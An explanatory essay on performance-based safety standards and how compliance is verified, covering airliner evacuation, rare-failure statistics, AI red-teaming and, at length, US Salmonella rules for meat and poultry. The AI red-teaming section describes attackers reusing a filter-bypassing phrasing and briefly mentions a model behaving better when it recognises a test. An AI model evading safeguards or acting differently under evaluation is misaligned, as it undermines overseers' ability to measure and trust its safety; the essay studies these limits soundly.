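# Performance-based safety standards for AI and how to verify that they are met

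## What an outcome-based safety standard is and how compliance can be shown

An outcome-based safety standard specifies a result a company must achieve, or a harm it must avoid, and lets the company choose the method. Regulators more often call it a performance-based standard. A prescriptive rule instead specifies the method, material or design the company must use. For example, offshore oil platforms discharge water that contains traces of oil. A government can set a prescriptive rule that requires every platform to install a particular technology for separating the oil from the water, or a performance-based standard that limits the concentration of oil in the discharge and lets each operator decide how to meet the limit.

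An inspector can check the first rule by looking for the separator. The second rule is closer to what the government wants, a clean sea, and it lets an operator switch to a better or cheaper separator without asking permission. But the inspector now needs samples, instruments and some reason to think that the water is similar on days without a visit. This is manageable for oil in water, but it gets much harder when the harm is rare, when it takes years to show, or when people cause it deliberately and change their methods once blocked.

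### Four kinds of rule

The oil example comes from the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (US National Academies Special Report 324, 2018). The federal pipeline regulator had asked for a comparison of prescriptive and performance-based regulation. The report concludes that people use both labels too loosely for such a comparison to mean much. It instead classifies rules by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to a harm ("micro") or the overall risk ("macro").

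Prescriptive, or micro-means, rules tell a company to take a specific step, such as installing a particular type of valve or building a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. A micro-ends rule also deals with one contributor to harm but sets a required result, such as a ceiling on sulphur dioxide emissions. Most people mean this type when they speak of a performance-based standard. Macro-means, or management-based, rules require a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and revise it at intervals. A macro-ends rule imposes a general duty. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, obliges employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Authorities usually enforce a general duty through penalties or liability after something has gone wrong, which weakens it as a safeguard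 against disasters. A company may think an accident too unlikely to plan for, or count on bankruptcy to limit what it would have to pay.

Management-based rules are the ones most often mislabelled as performance-based. The pipeline regulator itself used that term for its requirement that companies run "integrity management" programmes. The confusion is understandable because such a rule, like a cap on emissions, leaves the company free to choose its equipment and procedures. But it dictates how the company must manage itself, and a company can comply in full without showing that accidents have become rarer. The operator of the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 was under a rule of this type. The label matters because people who hear "performance-based" tend to assume that someone is measuring performance.

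There is still a respectable reason to regulate management. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) observe that a rule can intervene when a company plans, when it acts, or when its activity produces results for society. They argue that intervening at the planning stage works best where companies differ greatly and results are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Colton Crum have since extended this argument to AI. The Transportation Research Board committee reasoned similarly about catastrophes. If nobody can show that the risk of a rare disaster has fallen, a rule that requires companies to show this is of little use, and steady attention to risk inside the company may be the best a regulator can require.

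### The parts of a standard

Outcome-based standards vary greatly in how specific they are. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of US regulators and researchers, gives two versions of a rule about vegetation beside railway tracks. The loose version requires the railway to control vegetation so that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", which leaves the inspector to judge whether it has done either. The tight version requires the vegetation to stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector can measure that distance, but it is only a proxy for fire risk and may be a poor one in a dry summer.

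Writing a tight standard requires settling six things. For example, section 25.803 of the US federal aviation regulations requires the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats to show that everyone aboard can get out within 90 seconds.

| Part | What it settles | Airliner evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What the rule exists to prevent | People die because they cannot leave a crashed, possibly burning aircraft in time |
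| Proxy measure | The measurable quantity that stands in for the harm | Time to get everyone from the cabin to the ground |
| Threshold | The value that separates a pass from a fail | 90 seconds |
| Test | The procedure that produces the measurement | A live demonstration under simulated emergency conditions |
| Pass rule | How results turn into a verdict, including how many runs and how many failures the regulator accepts | The full seating capacity plus the required crew must be out within the limit |
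| Consequence of failing | What the company loses | No certification for that number of seats |

A company can satisfy every row of such a table and still leave people in danger, because the rows may not match one another. In the evacuation rule, the weakest connection is between the test and the harm. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *AC 25.803-1A*, the 90-second limit for manufacturers dates from 1967, and the demonstration was meant to show the basic capability of a new aircraft. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 Seconds* asks how many past demonstrations would have met the limit in actual accident conditions. It also warns that some airlines may have built their crew procedures on the assumption that one exit of each pair will always be usable, although both may be blocked in a real crash.

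Engineers distinguish validation, which is evidence that a method can achieve the required result, from verification, which is evidence that the method is achieving that result in practice. A successful evacuation demonstration validates a cabin layout, but it does not verify that an airline's crews will empty the aircraft in 90 seconds years later, with frightened passengers on board.

### Three ways of checking

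The most direct way to check compliance is to measure the harm, or something very close to it, in the field. The standard example is a smokestack monitor that continuously records emissions. Participants at a workshop described by Coglianese and colleagues largely agreed that outcome-based standards work well where such measurement is possible. Rare disasters can't be measured this way, because a long period without an accident may mean that the rules are working or only that the accident has not happened yet. In early 2010, many observers thought US offshore drilling rules were working, and President Obama said in a speech that technology had made drilling significantly safer. Weeks later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers.

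A regulator that cannot wait for the harm can require a test before the product goes into use. The test may be physical, like the evacuation demonstration, but companies use computer models where a full trial would be too dangerous or expensive. These models depend on judgements that are easy to overlook. To model a fire in a building, for example, someone has to assume how people will react to the alarm and decide what temperature counts as survivable. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", meaning that a company may interpret its own model so that its preferred design looks safe, without intending to deceive. The same worry applies to any test that a company designs, runs and interprets itself.

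The third check is an audit of the company's process. Inspectors read the risk analysis, look at the maintenance records and ask whether staff do what the plan requires. This is the natural way to enforce a management-based rule. An audit can verify that a company follows its plan, but the Transportation Research Board committee cautioned that an agency without enough expertise may be unable to tell whether the plan is good. Some agencies supplement the audit by monitoring warning signs. For example, unusually frequent shutdowns at a nuclear reactor suggest that the plant has problems, even though the shutdowns themselves do not make it dangerous, and they come early enough for the regulator to step in. The committee favoured collecting data on such precursors, including near misses, but doubted that they track the risk of major accidents closely enough to serve as legal limits.

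### The case for outcomes, and the objection

The economic case for outcome-based standards is strong in theory. A company knows its own operations better than the government does, so if the government sets only the required result, the company can look for the cheapest way to achieve it. It can also adopt new techniques as soon as they become available, whereas a prescriptive rule may lock in the equipment that was current when officials drafted it. Official US policy has favored this approach for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, instructs agencies to "specify performance objectives" to the extent feasible, rather than dictate how companies must comply. Later administrations kept the order, and the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that the current administration has formally endorsed it.

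Outcome-based standards leave companies to work out how to comply, and this burden falls mostly on small ones. A firm with no engineers to spare may prefer plain instructions, so governments and trade associations publish codes of practice alongside many of these standards. If a regulator treats a published way of complying as sufficient without more proof, it becomes an accepted method. A company that follows an accepted method is in practice back under a prescriptive rule, and its safety depends on whether the method is sound.

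The more basic objection is that outcomes can be hard to measure. Law professor Cary Coglianese argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that enthusiasm for performance-based standards rests mostly on theory, and that they can work badly or create new problems when a regulator cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Companies that are free to choose how they meet a standard can also find ways to evade it, as Volkswagen did for seven years with US limits on nitrogen oxides.

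A safety standard can fail to achieve its purpose even when companies comply honestly. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of US rules requiring child-resistant containers for medicines. Manufacturers met the standard with caps that many adults could not open either. Frustrated adults then left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning that the rule was supposed to reduce. Regulators took years to add a test for adult access. Similarly, the first air bag crash tests used dummies the size of an average man, and the bags that passed put children and smaller adults at risk. In both cases the companies did what the test required, but the regulator had left something important out of the test.

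This critique rests on real but individual examples, and prescriptive rules have failed too. The workshop participants in 2002 found hardly any systematic evidence on whether outcome-based standards outperform the alternatives, and in 2018 the National Academies committee still complained that the evidence was anecdotal. Coglianese co-wrote the workshop report and sat on the committee, so these sources are not fully independent of one another. The critique does establish that a regulator gains little by writing an outcome into law if it cannot observe that outcome or a good proxy for it.

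### The arithmetic of rare failures

For rare failures, one can calculate how much observation is needed. Suppose a product fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5%, since any higher rate would make such a clean run implausible. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, this is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

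The rule is routine in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the drug may still cause it in as many as 1 patient in 1,000. The bound also depends on the researchers noticing the side effect when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

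Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a single failure. This rule is severe even for good products. A product with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. The regulator can soften the rule by allowing one failure, but the same claim then requires roughly 47,000 trials.

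*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes one failure per 100 million miles as the level at which a self-driving car would match the average human driver. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a failure to show that it meets that level. Waymo, the leading operator, had driven a little over 20 million miles by the time of *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). That paper restates an older finding that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could demonstrate it. Software updates make this harder still, because the miles driven before an update are evidence about a different version of the software.

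AI developers face the same calculation. People could misuse a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, for instance. Developers therefore add safeguards, measures that lower the chance that the model causes or enables harm, such as filters on requests and answers, controls on who gets access, and monitoring of use. Safeguard efficacy is how far a safeguard lowers the probability or severity of a stated harm, against a stated kind of attacker. To estimate it, developers rely heavily on red-teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs try to defeat it. Some red-teamers use a fixed list of harmful requests, known as a benchmark, and count how often the model complies. Others adjust each attempt based on the last. Because a filter that blocked everything would pass either kind of test,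 a fair assessment also needs the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to tests of this kind. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, its failure rate can be bounded at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with the usual 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass a test of that size about 95% of the time, so a clean result gives almost no evidence of whether the rate is that high or much lower. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts and can support a bound of about 1 in 700. This limitation applies only to rare failures, but those are the ones that matter for the gravest harms. For a kind of harm that an unsafe model would produce once in a hundred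 requests, 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out that rate at the same confidence level.

### When the bound fails

Even these numbers are too optimistic, because they assume independent trials. Benchmark developers typically write a modest number of templates and then vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a family of similar prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 30,000 prompts then carries about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900. The correction is approximate, but correlation between similar prompts clearly weakens the bound.

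A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that testers who try each prompt only once or a few times systematically underestimate the risk. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat repeated answers to a single prompt as independent trials and compute an exact bound on the probability of a harmful answer, but the bound covers only that prompt at one setting. In their worked example, the model gave no harmful answers at a lower "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, and four at a higher one.

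An attacker who adapts makes the calculation less reliable than either of these does. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a filter. A tester who draws 30,000 phrasings at random will very probably see no failures and will correctly report a rate below 1 in 10,000. But an attacker has no reason to draw at random. Once she finds the phrasing that works, she can use it every time and share it with others, and the filter will fail on each of their attempts. The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if real users send the same mix of inputs as the tester. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it remains unclear how well the benchmarks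 match what attackers send.

Hiring skilled red-teamers who adapt as attackers do makes the test more realistic, but it also reduces *n*, the number of independent trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one independent trial. If she fails to break the safeguard, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which such campaigns succeed is 95%. A second trial requires a different person to start from scratch.

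Skilled red-teaming can still be good evidence if the testers know how often they succeed when there is something to find. Kaur proposes running the same kind of campaign against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and estimating how often a campaign would raise a false alarm on an acceptable model. Suppose campaigns report a danger in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the same result cuts the odds by a third. These percentages are illustrative, and the real evidence would be weaker if a model recognised the test and behaved better during it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind, but almost none report how often their red-teamers succeed against them.

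## Food safety: required kill steps and Salmonella limits

The United States has two outcome-based standards for Salmonella in meat and poultry, both run by the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). One covers food that a factory sells ready to eat, such as cooked turkey, and requires the process to kill a stated fraction of any Salmonella in it. The other covers raw products and limits how often samples may test positive. According to FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024), Salmonella from all sources infects more than 1.3 million people in the country each year.

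A processor can prove in a laboratory that a cooking process achieves the required kill, then meet the requirement in production by controlling and checking the temperature. The Salmonella limit on raw products has worked less well. A court struck down the main penalty for exceeding it in 2001, and FSIS has since conceded that contamination fell for years without any visible effect on illness.

### Counting bacteria in powers of ten

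A log10 reduction is a tenfold cut. If *N*₀ live bacteria go into a process and *N* come out, the log reduction is log10(*N*₀/*N*).

| Log10 reduction | Share that survives | Survivors from 10 million | Where US rules require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Juice |
| 6.5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 3 | Cooked beef, including roast and corned beef |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | Cooked poultry |

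These differences look small as percentages. A 5-log process kills 99.999% of the bacteria and a 7-log process kills 99.99999%, but the 5-log process leaves a hundred times as many alive. The meat and poultry figures refer to Salmonella. The juice rule, which the Food and Drug Administration enforces, refers to the hardest to kill of the dangerous microbes likely to occur in that juice.

A required reduction protects people only if it is large enough for the contamination in the raw meat. FSIS based the meat and poultry figures in its 1999 rule on the most contaminated samples from its national surveys of raw product, plus a margin for statistical uncertainty. For poultry, this gave a worst case of about 10^6.7, or 5 million, Salmonella in the 143 grams of raw meat that cook down to a 100-gram serving. A 7-log reduction leaves 10^−0.3, or an average of one live cell in every two servings.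 The worst case for beef was about 10^6.2, or 1.6 million, and a 6.5-log reduction leaves the same average. Poultry has the stricter figure because its worst case is more contaminated, not because its Salmonella are harder to kill. Hardly any meat is as contaminated as these worst cases. If a serving starts with 100 cells, the chance that even one survives a 7-log process is about 1 in 100,000.

The juice figure came from an advisory committee that the government consulted after unpasteurised apple juice contaminated with the bacterium E. coli O157:H7 killed a child in 1996. The committee recommended either a proven 5-log reduction or a process that would keep the yearly risk of illness below 1 in 100,000 for someone who drank 100 millilitres a day. For both foods, setting the standard required policy judgements about how bad a worst case to plan for and how much risk to accept after treatment.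 Processors do not have to repeat those judgements.

### Proving the kill in a laboratory

To show that a process achieves a seven-log reduction, a laboratory has to start with far more Salmonella than any real product would contain. If a sample of ordinary contaminated chicken contains 50 cells and none survives cooking, the experiment has demonstrated a reduction of less than two logs, even if the process can achieve more.

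Researchers grow several strains of Salmonella and mix tens of millions of cells into each gram of meat. They heat the samples under the least favourable conditions the process allows, measure the temperature at the slowest-warming spot, and count the surviving bacteria at intervals. At a constant temperature, the time the count takes to fall tenfold tends to stay the same. Microbiologists call this time the D-value, and a 7-log reduction takes about seven D-values.

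This method makes rare failures much easier to rule out than they are elsewhere, because each bacterium counts as a trial. If none of 30 million cells survives, the 3/*n* bound puts the survival rate below about 1 in 10 million. A laboratory can run that test in an afternoon. The trials are not fully independent, because all the bacteria in one piece of meat share its fat content and cold spots, so careful studies repeat the experiment on separate batches.

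A laboratory result does not show that a particular plant can reproduce it. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (10 July 2026) describes two elements of validation. The first is scientific or technical support that a treatment controls Salmonella, including the exact operating conditions on which the result depends. The second is a demonstration that the plant can carry out the treatment and get the intended result. To avoid bringing Salmonella into a working plant, operators typically show that their equipment reaches the required conditions, or test it with a harmless microbe that is about as hard to kill.

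Most processors rely on an accepted method, FSIS's published tables of times and temperatures that achieve the required kill, instead of commissioning a laboratory study. For the 6.5-log reduction in beef, the required time is 112 minutes at 130°F (54.4°C) but only 4 minutes at 145°F (62.8°C). That is about 17 minutes per log at the lower temperature and about 37 seconds per log at the higher one.

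An inspector can check such a process by reading a temperature chart, but the chart may leave out humidity. Bacteria on a dry surface withstand heat better than bacteria on a moist one, so meat in a dry oven can reach the temperature in the table while more of the Salmonella on its surface survives. FSIS's guidance therefore sets humidity conditions too. A processor who follows the time and temperature but ignores the humidity is not using the method that the research supports.

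The juice rule requires extra testing where regulators trust the validation less. Citrus processors may count treatments of the fruit's surface towards the required 5-log reduction, on the assumption that the inside of sound fruit is clean. Those that do must test a small sample for every 1,000 gallons of juice for ordinary E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination. If two samples in a run of seven test positive, the rule treats the process as inadequate. Processors who heat the juice itself do not have to do this testing.

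### A limit for meat that nobody has cooked

Raw meat has no kill step. A 1996 FSIS rule required every meat and poultry plant to adopt a Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) plan. Under HACCP, a plant lists the hazards in its process and identifies the steps where it can control them. It then sets limits for those steps, monitors them, and takes corrective action whenever a limit is missed. This is a management-based rule, and it has the usual weakness that a plant can faithfully follow a poor plan. The rule therefore added an outcome-based check, in which FSIS itself tested the finished product for Salmonella.

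FSIS calculated the national prevalence of Salmonella in each type of product and used it as the limit, which was 7.5% for ground beef. A plant therefore only had to do no worse than the industry average, whereas the kill requirement was based on a judgement about how much risk a serving should carry.

Inspectors took 53 samples and passed the plant if at most 5 were positive. Five in 53 is 9.4%, so the rule left some room for bad luck. The chance of passing with a true contamination rate *p* is the binomial sum

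P(pass) = Σ C(53, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(53−*k*), for *k* from 0 to 5.

A plant whose true rate equals the 7.5% limit passes about 80% of the time, and one at 15%, twice the limit, passes about 17% of the time. On any single set of samples, many average plants would therefore have failed and some bad ones would have passed.

FSIS dealt with this by reserving its heaviest penalty, the suspension of inspection, for plants that failed three sets in a row. If the sets are independent and nothing at the plant changes, a plant at 7.5% has less than a 1% chance of failing three in a row, and a plant at 15% has about a 56% chance. The rule therefore protected average plants very well, but it let almost half of the plants with double the permitted contamination escape suspension over three sets.

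### Supreme Beef

The rule was tested in court in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture*. Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2001) recounted the history in his opinion for the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Supreme Beef, which processed and ground meat, adopted its HACCP plan in June 1998, and FSIS began sampling that November. In the first set of samples, 47% tested positive for *Salmonella*, more than six times the limit.

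The company made changes and asked for time. The second set, in the spring of 1999, was 20.8% positive. Supreme appealed, saying its own tests on parallel samples had found only 7.5%, which would have met the standard. FSIS rejected the appeal. Chance is unlikely to explain the official figure, since a plant with a true rate of 7.5% would produce 11 or more positives in 53 samples only about once in 600 sets. The two laboratories may, however, have used different methods.

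Five weeks into the third set, FSIS told the company that it was heading for another failure. In October, FSIS gave notice that it would suspend inspection, which effectively closes a plant because a company cannot legally sell meat without the federal stamp. Supreme promised to reach 7.5% within 180 days but gave no specifics. It sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave. A district court kept the plant open and later ruled that the standard exceeded the department's legal powers. The appeals court agreed in December 2001, by which time Supreme was in liquidation.

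The dispute was over whether a failed Salmonella test proves that a plant is insanitary. The law treats meat as adulterated if a company has prepared or held it in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The court read "rendered" to mean that something harmful must have happened to the meat inside the plant. Supreme said it had failed because it bought beef trimmings that arrived with more Salmonella than other cuts, and the department did not dispute this. FSIS had sampled only the finished product and not the incoming meat, so it could not tell whether the Salmonella came from the plant or from the trimmings. A high result therefore could not establish that conditions in the plant were insanitary.

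The department replied that contamination spreads in a grinder, and that a plant should match its controls to the meat it buys. The court found the first point insufficient because the law did not regard Salmonella in raw meat as injurious, given that ordinary cooking kills it. The second point makes good sense for public health, since the bacteria cause the same illness wherever they came from, and a plant can choose its suppliers. But the department was defending its test as a proxy for conditions in the plant, and it was a flawed proxy because the results also depended on the meat the plant bought.

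Higginbotham did not accept Supreme's broader argument that the department could never use Salmonella tests as evidence about a plant. He also distinguished an older case in which another court upheld a rule requiring processors to heat and salt smoked fish to prevent botulism. That rule controlled a step inside the plant and did not limit the bacteria in incoming fish. A required kill step is therefore easier to defend in court than a limit on the finished raw product.

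### Grading plants in public

FSIS still tests for Salmonella. It now uses failures mainly to decide which plants need a thorough review of their food safety systems, and it publishes how each plant performs.

It also replaced the separate sets of samples with a moving window. FSIS (2013) described the window as a set number of consecutive results from one plant, and the agency later chose the past 52 weeks of results. Each new result replaces the oldest, so a plant cannot pass a test and then loosen its controls until the next one. For chicken parts such as breasts and wings, the limit is 8 positives in 52 samples, or about 15%.

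A plant is in category 1 if it has no more than half the permitted positives, category 2 if it has more than half but stays within the limit, and category 3 if it exceeds the limit. Food Safety Magazine's *FSIS to publish notice to revise Salmonella and Campylobacter categorization* describes how the agency began calculating categories from the window ending on the last Saturday of the previous month, with monthly updates on its website. The change also excluded follow-up samples from the calculation.

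Publication partly replaces the penalty that the court took away, since retailers and campaigners can look up suppliers. Consumer Reports' *The most contaminated poultry plants in the US* (2026) uses the agency's data to identify the worst performers. But the categories are still based on the yes-or-no test from 1996, which counts a chicken wing with one Salmonella cell and a wing with ten thousand as one positive each.

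### Cleaner chicken and no fewer patients

In 2024 FSIS reported that its standards had reduced the share of poultry products with Salmonella but had "yet to have an observable impact on human illness rates". Bill Marler, a food safety lawyer whose firm has petitioned FSIS for stricter rules, agrees. He says in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that the share of chicken samples testing positive fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, while the illness rate did not change.

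The government missed both its 2010 target of 6.8 Salmonella infections per 100,000 people and its 2020 target of 11.4. The average between 2010 and 2017 was 15.8, according to FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry*. The 2030 target of 11.5 is looser than either earlier target, but reaching it would still take a 25% cut.

Some of the gap comes from using a national illness rate to judge a poultry rule. PRIA's *USDA Admits Defeat on Chicken Safety, Asks for Help* (2025), a summary of an FSIS notice, puts poultry's share of foodborne Salmonella illness at roughly 25%. If halving the share of contaminated poultry also halved the illnesses it causes, total foodborne cases would fall by only about 12.5%, taking a rate of 15.8 down to 13.8. Poultry alone could deliver the 25% cut only if it stopped making anyone ill. Changes elsewhere could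 easily hide or exaggerate a 12.5% fall. At an FSIS (2022) roundtable, one speaker linked restaurant inspections in New York City to a fall of about 5% in infections relative to the rest of the state, and attributed a marked decline in the late 1990s to better control of Salmonella in eggs.

This does not show that the standard worked, however. FSIS's *2021-2023 National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria For Foods (NACMCF)* refers to 25 years without a meaningful reduction in infections attributed to poultry. Such attributions are uncertain, because they rely on outbreaks that investigators have traced to a food, and most cases belong to no known outbreak. Americans also eat more chicken than they did in the 1990s, so the number of contaminated meals may not fall even if a smaller share of pieces is contaminated. Even so, poultry cases should have fallen noticeably if the standard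 had worked as intended.

The dose offers a more direct explanation. Swallowing many Salmonella cells is more likely to make a person ill than swallowing a few, yet the standard measures only whether any are present. Suppose that, of 100 chickens, 18 carry 10 cells each and 2 carry 10,000 each. A better antimicrobial rinse clears 10 of the lightly contaminated birds. The share of positives drops from 20% to 10%, a large improvement under the standard, but the total number of bacteria falls by only half a percent. It is hard to establish whether something like this happened across the industry, because FSIS added bacterial counts to its testing programme only recently and has no long series to compare with the illness figures.

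Salmonella variants, called serotypes, also differ greatly in how often they make people ill. Salmonella Kentucky is common in American chickens but causes few infections in Americans. If plants and farms mostly eliminated serotypes like this one, fewer samples would test positive, but the number of illnesses would barely fall. SEJ's *More Dangerous, Drug-Resistant Salmonella Rising In US Poultry* (2026) relays a warning from sustainable farming advocates that the strains most likely to cause serious illness are becoming more common in poultry. If they are right, a yes-or-no test for Salmonella could not detect the change.

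No one has shown how much each factor contributed. Attribution explains much of why the national rate stayed flat, while dose and serotype more likely explain why poultry cases themselves did not fall. These last two factors also point to a specific defect in the proxy measure, which FSIS tried to correct.

### The 2024 proposal

In August 2024 FSIS proposed a rule under which raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey would count as adulterated if a sample contained both a high enough level of Salmonella and a detectable amount of a listed serotype. The level was at least 10 colony-forming units (roughly, live cells) per gram, or per millilitre of the liquid used to rinse the sample. The listed serotypes for chicken were Enteritidis, Typhimurium and I 4,[5],12:i:-, a close relative of Typhimurium. For turkey they were Hadar, Typhimurium and Muenchen. FSIS planned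 to revisit the lists at least every three to five years.

A plant would also have had to hold each sampled lot until the result came back, and could not have sold a lot that failed. The tests would have determined whether each sampled lot could be sold rather than rating the plant, and FSIS intended to phase out the public categories once the new tests were running.

The proposal also required slaughter plants to take paired samples, one early in processing and one after chilling, and to monitor the results statistically. The court in the Supreme Beef case had found this kind of before-and-after comparison missing, although the agency's model sampling plan used a general bacterial count instead of Salmonella. FSIS had also considered testing flocks before slaughter, but dropped the idea because the research did not support a threshold at that stage and small producers feared the cost.

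FSIS estimated that industry would pay $16.4 million a year, mainly for holding product, and that the net benefit would be $4.1 million. These sums are small for a disease on this scale, which suggests that FSIS did not expect the limit to catch many lots.

The proposal drew 7,089 comments, of which 1,415 were unique letters and most of the rest came from organised campaigns. FSIS withdrew it on 25 April 2025. The withdrawal notice, *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025), lists the most contested issues, including the agency's legal authority, the choice of levels and serotypes, scientific support, statistical monitoring, economic impact and the burden on small growers and processors. FSIS said only that these issues deserve further consideration and did not rule on any of them.

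The legal objection rests on a distinction in the meat and poultry laws. Food containing an added harmful substance is adulterated if the substance may make it injurious to health, but if the substance occurs naturally, the food is adulterated only when the amount would ordinarily make it injurious. Industry groups hold that Salmonella occurs naturally in poultry. *USDA-FSIS Describes Vision for Science-Based Approach to Reducing Salmonella in Poultry* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Michael Hansen of Consumer Reports argued at a public meeting on 14 January 2026 that Salmonella at 1 unit per gram or more is an added substance, because processing spreads it from bird to bird. If Hansen is right, FSIS can act against contaminated raw poultry without proving anything about conditions in the plant.

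### A limit that FSIS does not enforce

FSIS already has one numerical Salmonella limit for raw poultry. In May 2024 it declared that breaded stuffed chicken products that look cooked but are raw inside are adulterated if they contain 1 colony-forming unit or more of Salmonella per gram. People undercook these products because they look cooked, which weakens the usual assumption that cooking will kill the bacteria. FSIS planned to start testing the raw chicken used in them in May 2025, postponed the start to November, and then postponed it again without setting a new date.

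FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) attributes the delay to the test. A government study found that the planned method would report a sample with 0.9 units per gram as at or over the legal limit of 1 unit per gram 75% of the time, and a sample with 0.5 units per gram 40% of the time. A company could therefore lose product that met the limit.

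This is a real defect in a test that decides whether a company may sell its goods, but improving the chemistry is not the only way to address it. FSIS could require two positive results before acting. If the errors were independent, that would reduce false alarms at 0.5 units from 40% to 16%, though it would also miss more of the product that is over the limit. FSIS could also act only on results somewhat above the legal limit. Consumer Reports has called the delay unfounded. *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* (Beach, 2026) reports that the group asked for data on methods the department had earlier considered adequate. According to OFW Law's *June Food and Agriculture Regulatory Recap* (2026), FSIS was reviewing the data and would report back.

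### The position now

The sides remained divided at the January 2026 meeting. The Meat Institute, the National Chicken Council and other industry bodies supported the withdrawal of the 2024 proposal, while Consumer Reports, the Center for Science in the Public Interest and Stop Foodborne Illness wanted FSIS to go ahead with the proposal. Mindy Brashears, the microbiologist who heads food safety at the department, asked for strategies suited to plants of different sizes and said that the agency's own sampling cannot capture the whole problem. The National Chicken Council afterwards called for modernising the existing performance standards, according to a summary of its comments by CPIF, a poultry trade group.

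*USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (Food Safety Magazine, 2026) describes a voluntary pilot that FSIS invited poultry plants to join in June. A plant can join by measuring Salmonella levels at points along its production line (which FSIS calls biomapping) or by adding a validated Salmonella control step to its HACCP plan. FSIS would assess participants over an initial 13-week period that can extend to 52 weeks. Participants may also ask to take fewer of the routine samples that regulations require.

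A shorter window reveals a deteriorating plant sooner but provides fewer samples to judge it by. Suppose FSIS samples a plant once a week and the plant's true Salmonella rate is 30%, about double the limit for chicken parts. Under the 52-week rule of at most 8 positives, the plant would pass about 1% of the time. If FSIS scaled the rule down to at most 2 positives in 13 samples, it would pass about 20% of the time. More frequent sampling would solve this, and so might the plant's own measurements, if FSIS can trust them.

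Marler objects that the pilot treats plants more leniently in return for data that FSIS may never use to regulate, and that FSIS may stop publishing participants' categories. He also points out that the agency would need to count bacteria and identify serotypes to enforce a limit. ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* reports that by August 2026 the agency was moving its testing towards bacterial levels and highly pathogenic serotypes, under a plan called Salmonella SAFE. The older performance standards still apply, and FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) of 5 June records another round of published plant categories.

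### Why the kill requirement is easier to verify

The required kill is a property of the process. A seven-log reduction is a ratio, so a laboratory can establish it once, with as many bacteria as it needs, and the answer does not depend on which farm supplied the birds. The worst-case starting load already allows for differences between batches, as long as the original surveys did not underestimate contamination. The Salmonella rate in raw chicken, by contrast, depends on the farm, the transport, the slaughter line, the supplier and the test. A change in any of these can alter the rate, and the rate alone does not show which one changed.

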